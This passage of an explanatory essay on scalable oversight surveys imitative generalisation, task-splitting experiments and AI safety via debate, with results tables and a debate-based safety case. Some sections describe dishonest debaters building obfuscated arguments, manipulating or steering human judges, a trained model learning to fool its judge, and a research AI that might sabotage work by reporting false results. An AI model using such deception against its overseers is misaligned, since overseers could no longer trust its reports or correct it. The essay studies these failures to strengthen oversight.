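Barnes's partial answer to this kind of worry was that people only have to judge whether a change makes the library better or worse, rather than give a probability for the whole library, and that an amplified system can help them. That would deal with the case of Ann, Bob and Cat, because copies can follow a chain of comparisons one link at a time, much as they can count 1s. It might not help with faults that people notice only when they read something whole. For example, a detective may feel that a witness's story is too neat even though every sentence in it is believable.

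In 2022, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues took up the problem of judging large Z. Irving thought Z would probably end up being the weights (parameters) of a neural network, and Christiano came to a similar view. Barnes had suggested a version of this in which the notes are a network with labels on its parts, such as "responds to dogs' ears" on a certain unit. People could then reject an implausible label. If a supposed husky detector switched on whenever a snow detector did, whatever the ears and tail looked like, they would know something was wrong. But this requires people to understand the inside of a neural network, and a network's knowledge may be as hard to put into words as a translator's.

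In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving wrote that he didn't see how anyone could explain a model's statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. He saw two ways to stay safe despite this. The simplified explanation could be close enough to what the model has learned that the difference doesn't matter, or developers could restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

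Even with short notes, the method depends on how well people judge plausibility. Their hunches about huskies are probably sound because they have seen plenty of dogs, but their hunches about proteins have been tested much less. Hunches are also hard to check, since people often can't say where they come from. The search also relies on a model's inexact prediction of what people would find plausible, so searching for the highest score will tend to find notes that the model rates more highly than people would.

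## Experiments on splitting up reasoning

Christiano expected experiments to help show whether a group can do difficult thinking in small pieces. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran several such experiments with people between 2018 and 2020, and other researchers have since run them with language models. If a group fails at something one person can do, the task may depend on an ability that can't be split into smaller steps. But the group may also have had too little time, or its members may have left each other bad notes.

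Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes ways to split a task among people who each have 15 minutes. They can take turns and leave notes for each other, or ask each other smaller questions, as in amplification. Ought warns that a group may fail even if nobody does anything that looks like a mistake, because nobody sees the whole. The group could check its own work for such failures, but checking is another complex problem that it may be unable to solve in pieces.

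### Programming in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018 Ought tested turn-taking in an experiment called Relay, to see how people would split a task if the software didn't make them ask and answer sub-questions (Ought, 2018). *Solving math problems by relay*, the organisers' write-up, reports that 103 programmers volunteered. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One simple problem is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

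Each player saw the problem, the code so far and a shared document of notes. After ten minutes they handed over to someone who had not yet seen any of the work. In a total of 48 hours of work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

This poor result is weaker evidence than it seems. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem got only 72 minutes of work. The organisers didn't rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. One of them later said that the experiment hadn't revealed much about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the result.

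On one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and solved it. On another, a chain of 41 players never fixed a one-line bug. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Every player could read the whole problem, so Relay didn't test whether people need to see the whole input. Its failures seem to come mostly from short turns and poor notes. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, which is hard in ten minutes, but a programmer with an hour could probably do it.

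### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) split up only the judging of an argument. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they thought was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

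Each judge saw only one step, either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought also tried showing judges the claim alone, and the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
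|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

With subclaims, the group accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures are biased in the method's favour, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results. Judges disagreed so much that 91% of the accepted claims were true under the rule used in the last row, but only 60% were under another rule. Ought called the method brittle and said that the results didn't show whether subclaims improved on quotations alone.

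Some mistakes happened because the meaning was spread over the whole review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. Another reviewer described at length what a character called Ruth has to put up with. The paragraph was positive as a whole, but the reviewer didn't say much about the film's quality in any single sentence.

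These cases are Ought's best evidence of judgements that require the whole input. But the first review also mentioned that one of the activists was a college graduate, so the second expert might have won the point if the rules had allowed explanations as well as quotations. Ought expected to handle such cases better with larger arguments, and hoped to build some with five levels. It would be much stronger evidence that the ability can't be split if the same errors persisted however many levels Ought added.

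Other errors came partly from ordinary mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. Ought looked closely at 12 true claims that the group had rejected and found that such mistakes had contributed to eight of the rejections.

### Whether companies are a fair comparison

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay he called deliberately one-sided that people should have expected Relay to fail, because anyone who has worked at a company knows how badly people split up intellectual work. He thought most people in bureaucracies are trying to help, but bureaucracies perform badly because coordination is hard.

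One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows little law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a contract expert would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. Businesses have had good reason for centuries to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no general solution.

Much of what the lawyer doesn't know is probably reasoning that the owner hasn't voiced. The owner might be willing to mention that a supplier is always late, but not realise that a contract could deal with it. A lawyer who asks enough questions can recover some of this reasoning, as interviewers did with the surgeons. The example shows that splitting knowledge between two people makes the work harder, but not that the work becomes impossible.

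Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that, unlike employees, copies of one model can all be trying to do the same task, and developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. He added that amplification could approximate groups far larger than any company. If each worker can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought someone should test it on people. He saw no reason to expect size to help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

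Wei Dai added that, according to economic theories, organisations are inefficient mostly because people have different interests, which copies might not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Relay doesn't settle the disagreement, because Shah had also predicted poor results. Before anyone played, he guessed that solving one hard puzzle by relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, and would need about 1,500 players.

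Other commenters pointed out that large companies do things no individual could. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also work a hundred times as many hours. Amplification depends on whether they can succeed when each person does only a small, simple part. Assembly lines show that some problems split well, but a plan that relies on splitting may fail if even one important subproblem doesn't split well.

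An engineer in the discussion explained why this might happen. Ten people can design a more complicated device than one person can, but in his experience only if they keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and someone who knows only about the laser won't think of it. This is only one engineer's recollection, but it is better evidence about abilities that can't be split up than the general inefficiency of companies is, because it identifies something a narrow specialist would miss that someone with the whole design in mind can notice. Copies that see only tiny pieces would also know less about the whole than most employees do, so in that respect companies may make splitting up work look easier than it would be for the copies.

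### Puzzles with explicit steps

Language models make it possible to try splitting on a much larger scale. In an early example, EleutherAI, a research group, had OpenAI's GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17% right in steps and 1.6% directly. Splitting helped, but one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

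In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found a way to make such errors very rare. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best models usually failed with more than five or six disks when they wrote out all the moves themselves.

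Meyerson and colleagues called a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, separately for each move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. They repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. They also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

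If the model is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of k votes gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. Without voting, it has practically no chance of getting a million moves right in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

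The Towers of Hanoi is about the easiest case for splitting:

- The current position contains everything that matters for the next move, so a worker who knows nothing else about the task loses nothing.
- The researchers could write down a strategy that always gives the right move, and they decided in advance what counted as a step.
- Each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so a computer can count identical votes.

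Translation, Dai's example of a skill that is hard to split, has none of these advantages. Two good translations may use different words, so a computer couldn't just count identical votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a program to solve their puzzle. Their result shows that a task's length needn't prevent splitting if its steps are explicit and the workers' errors are mostly independent, but it has little bearing on abilities that require the whole input.

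Splitting up a task can fail even when its steps are explicit. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same extreme splitting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two blocks of pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. OpenAI's o4-mini failed with more than 11 pieces a side, although 12 a side takes only 168 moves. On a few hard steps it was wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same mistake. Voting then makes errors more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of winning to about 23%.

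Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side by having it predict eight moves at once whenever its votes disagreed, so that a contradiction a few moves later could reveal a mistake. The position still contained all the information needed for the next move, and different steps were hard for different models. So the failures came from the models' habitual mistakes and don't show that the task was impossible to divide.

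### Summarising books and answering questions

A book summary depends much more on the whole text. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could demonstrate and judge the small steps without reading the whole book. People who had read the books rated the final summary as highly as the average human-written summary for about 5% of them.

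Many of the summaries read like lists of events. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model misinterpreted a request for a character's hand as a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also warned that a detail in a mystery may only turn out to be important much later. A worker summarising the early chapters may leave it out, and people working from that summary cannot recover it.

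These errors come from not seeing the whole book, but Wu and colleagues used a fixed procedure that only passed summaries upwards. In a more flexible procedure, the worker who reads the ending could ask another to search the early chapters for a missing key. The results therefore show that one way of dividing the task loses information, but leave open whether a better way would too.

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model break questions into sub-questions, answer each one separately, and combine the answers. This was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, but the model's final answers depended more on the reasoning it had written. Developers might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for reasoning they can check.

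### Several agents compared with one

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent gave separate searches to several helpers. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test, and did especially well on questions with many independent parts, such as finding the board members of a long list of companies. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may have come from using more tokens.

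*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) is an attempt to remove this advantage by giving both arrangements the same number of reasoning tokens. Multi-hop questions require linking several facts, for example to find out where the director of a certain film was born. Across three families of models, one agent did as well as several or better. The paper's explanation uses a rule from information theory. If X is everything the first agent read, M is the message it passes on, and Y is the right answer, then

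I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. But a model may use a short message better than a long text full of distractions, which is probably part of why splitting helped with the Towers of Hanoi. The rule also doesn't imply that anything important must be lost, since an agent with a larger budget could pass on more of what it read.

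*PACE* (2026) cites several other comparisons with matched budgets. Most test debate or voting, where every agent can see the whole question, so they don't test splitting up reasoning. The largest, by Kim and colleagues, covered 260 configurations of agents with tools on six benchmarks. Adding agents helped less as the underlying model got better, and made performance worse once the model's own competence passed about 45%.

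In an earlier version of that study, from December 2025, results depended heavily on the task. Agents under a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where they could work on different parts at once. On a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the ones before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39–70% worse than a single agent. The rules of that task are explicit, so the agents probably did worse because of coordination overhead, not because the task needed judgement that nobody can put into words.

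Coding often requires coordination too. In 2025, Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, argued against using several agents. Its example was a copy of the game *Flappy Bird* in which one agent makes the background and another makes the bird. The background looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and the bird neither matches it nor moves as it should. Cognition gave no measurements, but the example is a clear case of unsaid reasoning, because each agent made choices about style that it didn't share with the other. Cognition recommended using a single agent or having agents share their full history, so that the second agent could see what the first had done and draw a bird to match.

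## Debate and the use of a judge's unexpressed knowledge

Workers who each see part of a task may miss something that one person who sees all of it would notice. Debate keeps that person as a judge and has two AIs find what she needs to look at. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after coming across the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

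### How a debate narrows a question

In a debate, two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so neither AI gains by covering up the other's mistakes. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to debate a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

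In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Neither of them has mentioned beaches or prices, but if Alice is good at debating and had a better objection, she would have used it. The judge can therefore learn something from the outcome about the arguments that weren't made.

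Long arguments work in a similar way. Suppose Alice's answer depends on a calculation of 1,024 steps, and Bob knows that one of them is wrong. Alice states the result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They then do the same with that half, and so on. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks only that step. An argument about a million times as long would take 20 more rounds.

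Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could decide any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a game of Go of limited length if both sides play perfectly. Without an opponent, an AI could convince the same judge only of answers that have a short proof. For real questions and real people, debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether it is.

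### What the judge contributes

Suppose Alice translates the French sentence "Je vous prie de bien vouloir patienter", a courteous request to wait, as "Kindly wait." Bob objects that this sounds irritated and offers "Would you mind waiting a moment, please?" A bilingual judge who reads the sentence in both languages hears at once that Bob is right, though she may be unable to say why "kindly" sounds cold to her.

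The judge's sense of tone decides the debate although nobody has described it. Bob doesn't need to share it, as long as he suspects that she would object. A model that imitates her has to reproduce her verdicts on new cases, while the debaters only need her verdict on the one case they disagree about. In this sense, a debate can use the judge's unexpressed knowledge without copying it. A choice between two debaters also carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand verdicts reveal at most 1,000 bits about how she judges, which is about the space a computer needs to store 125 letters.

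In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) hope to use people's knowledge of their own values in the same way. People often can't state the rules behind their intuitions about right and wrong, but they may still be able to say which of two outcomes is better.

In amplification, a person has to think of useful subquestions, which may be impossible when there are too many to choose from. In a debate, the AIs think of them, so the judge doesn't have to know what to ask, either. The bilingual judge might have read past "Kindly wait" if Bob hadn't drawn her attention to its tone.

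Some copying does take place over many debates, because debaters learn to predict what the judge will say in order to win. Human time is also expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. After training, developers can use Alice's first answer without holding a debate. Anything the system has learned about tone by then came from verdicts, without the judge's reasons, much as the models in Chakrabarty's study learned taste from people's choices between two pieces of writing.

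### When the judge sees too little

Narrowing a dispute can remove context that the judge needs. If Alice and Bob narrowed theirs to the meaning of the word "kindly", and the judge saw only that word, she might agree with Alice that it means "in a kind way". The debaters can avoid this by showing her the whole sentence, even if they disagree about only one word in it.

Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this can be enough, because an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then counting the final score. But a judge can't check the tone of a letter by reading three words at a time. Irving and colleagues also worry about conclusions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can attack any part of the summary. This works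 if the considerations simply add up, but it's less clear that it works otherwise.

Showing the judge more is also risky, because a clever AI might manipulate her through what it writes. Irving and colleagues want to keep statements short so that manipulation would take several statements and the opponent could point it out. Amplification involves the same trade-off.

The judge may also lack the intuition that a case requires, though sometimes this doesn't matter. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't understand any of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Judgments about tone don't have this logical structure. If the judge of the translation spoke no French,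 Bob could show her dictionary entries and similar sentences, but he couldn't give her a French speaker's sense of tone during a debate. She would have to decide which debater sounded more believable, and Alice may be better at sounding believable.

### When the judge is reliably wrong

People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who is willing to reconsider when Bob points out a bias could give better verdicts than she would alone. A judge who enjoys having her prejudices confirmed would reward the AI that does so. There may therefore be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it makes verdicts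 worse. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and say they don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

Using more judges doesn't solve this, because a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to repeat a shared mistake, as happened with o4-mini's habitual errors. If each of 11 judges independently has a 40% chance of answering a misleading question correctly, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

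In one of Irving and Askell's informal experiments, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson acting as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and chose the expert who was lying. The honest expert could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't know about it, because the judge hadn't said what she was thinking. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. A judge's unexpressed reasoning can therefore lead to a wrong decision as well as help reach a right one, and some of it is reasoning the judge could put into words but hasn't.

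A judge can also react to how a debater words a point. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates wording from evidence. A model writes each turn of a debate from a fixed plan of facts and conclusions, while a second plan controls only how the turn connects them. If changing only the second plan changes the verdict, the evidence can't explain the change.

### Human judgement as an oracle

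*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, the computer science term for a box that answers questions without revealing how. This is a good mathematical model of unexpressed knowledge, but it creates a problem for some famous theorems that show how a single powerful AI could prove things to a much weaker checker. Those theorems require an exact description of the procedure for checking an answer, so they fail when part of that procedure is an oracle. The paper proves that two competing AIs can overcome this limitation.

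In the simplest version of doubly efficient debate, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and a person checks that step. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the reasoning is. Suppose an AI drafts a contract where a misplaced comma could cost millions. Lawyers would normally read the whole draft, but here they would read only the few sentences that Bob disputes. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater also needs little more computing power than solving the problem alone would take. The 2018 theory had allowed debaters unlimited computing power.

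People don't always agree, so in another version the oracle's answers are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear flaws, which requires judgement. Alice leaves out a study and says that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, a group of human raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

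The number of human answers needed is then proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's judgements. If K is 5, changing the probability of every human answer by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final conclusion by less than five points. Although the number of answers is constant, it can be large. Taken literally, the published protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers, about 20 million even if K is 1. The theorem describes how the number grows, and a practical scheme would have to use far fewer answers.

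The proofs also require Alice and Bob to predict human answers very accurately, since they can't ask people about every step while working. After training, developers stop asking people questions and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The judge's knowledge is then available only to the extent that the two models have learned to predict it.

Alice must also be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this reasoning may be far too long to write in a form people can judge, even when the AI's own version is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

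### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The halving procedure only works if Bob can say which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that he often can't. In their debates about physics problems, which used human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

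The simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none smaller than some number X and none larger than X. The honest debater can prove with a quick test that the number has factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But to say which, he would need to know something about where the factors are, and finding them is believed to be extremely hard. Splitting each range in two again doesn't help the honest debater.

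Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments were harder to deal with. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends each of these two claims in the same way. After many repetitions the error could be almost anywhere.

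Honest arguments can look much the same. In each of two examples from Barnes and Christiano, the debaters had set out around 30 claims with less than half the argument expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on one of the final claims.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. If Bob knows where the error is, ten rounds are enough to expose it. If he doesn't, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, and needs to check 512 different steps to have an even chance. Random checking works much better if a false argument has to contain many errors. If a tenth of the steps were wrong, checking 44 random ones would find an error about 99% of the time.

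In some debates, the AI is the one that can't report its reasoning. An expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another is cleaner, and she may be right. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident about far more questions than they can settle with an argument a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from experience with many examples, which they can't pass on in a debate. A model that has learned patterns from a huge amount of data could be in the same position. If a debater says it senses an error but can't find it, the judge can't tell whether it has noticed something or is only trying to win.

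One participant in the discussion of these results concluded that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. They described imitative generalisation, Christiano's scheme for learning notes that people find plausible, as an attempt to handle such knowledge, though some of those patterns may be hard to put into notes.

### Replacing objections with probabilities

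Prover-estimator debate, a newer set of rules, lets Bob express a suspicion without locating the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AIs different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks it is to be true.
2. Alice splits her argument into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
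3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim, until what is left is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gets a first reward for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate. She also says whether his numbers are too high or too low. If she is right, she gains more the further off they turn out to be, and if she is wrong, she loses the same amount.

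Suppose Alice makes 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that her answer is wrong and that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. Alice will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which Bob's number is off by only 1/1,024, so she earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can in general find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using only moderately more computing than she does.

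This allows Bob to use knowledge he can't explain. If he is reviewing code, he may be fairly sure that a long, tangled function contains a bug without knowing where. In an ordinary debate that feeling wouldn't count. Here he can express it as low probabilities, and Alice has to answer with good evidence that her code works, such as a range of tests.

It has a price, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. Alice can only be sure of winning with a true argument if it is *stable*. Suppose each of her subclaims is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are related to each other,

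P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it works, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. But in a chain of 1,024 necessary steps, one error anywhere breaks the chain. If each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, one of the steps is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,024.

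Splitting the chain in half reduces ρ to 2 for each split, but this doesn't really help because a truthful Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ten levels, that is 1/2,048. Bob has to keep his errors smaller than this to distinguish a truthful Alice from a lying one. In the proof, his work grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, a factor of more than four million, so it would be easier to check all 1,024 steps.

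This definition of stability dates from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original. They argue that the condition is natural for human judgement, since people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise claims all being exactly right. They also show that stability affects only usefulness. If an argument isn't stable, an honest Bob can still beat a lying Alice, but a truthful Alice may lose too.

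So the rules are more helpful to an AI that senses an error than to one that senses a truth. If Alice is right about a physics problem because of what she learned from thousands of examples, but the only argument people could check is a long and delicate chain, she will probably lose. She also has to know the answers to her own subclaims, and an AI that relies on hunches may not.

The final step still depends on people judging correctly. Alice chooses which subclaims to make and which one to pursue. If people reliably get a certain kind of claim wrong, she could steer the debate towards such a claim, and Bob would be penalised for giving the true probability. He could predict the human error instead, but then his probabilities might be inconsistent with those he gave earlier, and Alice could exploit that.

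### Experiments with human and model judges

In the first debate experiment, which Irving and colleagues published with the original proposal, the judge was an image-recognition network. It had learned to identify handwritten digits from six pixels, and got 59.4% right when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two programs each named a digit, one correctly and one falsely, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could use the most convincing of nine wrong digits. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

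The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was because the programs could only reveal pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player might have ruled out the 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. This is a small example of how a debate's rules can exclude evidence the judge needs.

Later experiments used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people who had read a story debated a question about it in front of a judge who hadn't. The only parts of the story the judge saw were those the debaters quoted. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used similar questions but had language models debate them,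 with both people and weaker models as judges. It compared these judges with others who had no help.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and some were sceptical of the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also compares judges' answers before and after a debate, to avoid crediting the debate with what they already knew.

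| Experiment | Judges | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A single adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | No help | 48% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Before the debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | People | Before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

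The gains aren't comparable, because the questions and the baselines differ. A single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, and a persuasive one can mislead the judge. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the judges in one set of experiments from 2024 agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the advisers improved. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried a fairer comparison, in which two advisers argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. This was their strongest baseline, so some of the benefit of a debate may come from hearing both sides.

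The COVID-19 experiment suggests that debate can help even stubborn judges. After a debate, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics and from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views. With a single adviser, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. When the adviser argued against what they already believed, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. So people sometimes give up a correct belief when they hear only one side.

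The 2026 comparison of people and models found a significant improvement for human judges. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so there is no evidence that it was more than chance. Weaker language models improved in some settings and got worse in others.

Other results with model judges are similarly mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested several kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results depended on the task.

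Two papers from 2026 test debate in its intended role, as a source of rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's view of that answer, and its verdict decides the reward. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained one model to play both Alice and Bob in front of a fixed, weaker judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the model soon overtook it. The researchers treated a fall in how well the verdicts matched the correct answers as a sign that the model was learning to fool the judge. Debate reduced this effect.

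### Whether anyone has tested intuition

None of the experiments with language tested a judgement like the one about "Kindly wait". The answers to the reading questions were in the text, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage. The COVID-19 claims were factual, and the code and logic problems had answers that a computer could check.

The experiment with handwritten digits comes closest to using a judge's unexpressed knowledge. The judge recognised shapes without giving reasons, and the debaters had to find pixels that it would respond to. But the judge was a small network, and the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates involved the debaters' intuition, not the judge's, and the debaters often couldn't use it.

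The gap has a practical cause. To find out whether the honest debater wins, researchers need questions with known answers. Irving and Askell add that the judge shouldn't know the answer in advance and should have some facts to check. These requirements are sensible, but they favour questions that someone can settle with a quotation or a calculation.

Researchers could still test an intuition by asking a panel of bilingual readers which of two translations has the right tone, keeping the cases on which nearly all of them agree, and having two AIs debate these in front of a new bilingual judge. Some judges would see the whole passage and others only the disputed phrase, which would show how much worse judges do with only the phrase. The panel could share a mistaken impression, so its agreement wouldn't prove a verdict right. But the experiment would show whether debate helps judges use what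 they know or leads them to abandon it. Debate could have the latter effect, since people who describe a robber's face sometimes become worse at recognising it.

### A safety case that relies on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what someone would have to show in order to rely on debate. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The case makes four claims:

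1. Training has made the AI good at debate.
2. An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest once the company is using it, because debate training continues.
4. The company uses it only where a few errors won't cause a disaster.

The second claim depends most on human judgement. If judges can't tell good research from bad, or reliably prefer a certain kind of bad research, then an AI can be excellent at debate and still be dishonest. The researchers present the case as a sketch, with open problems that must be solved before it is convincing.

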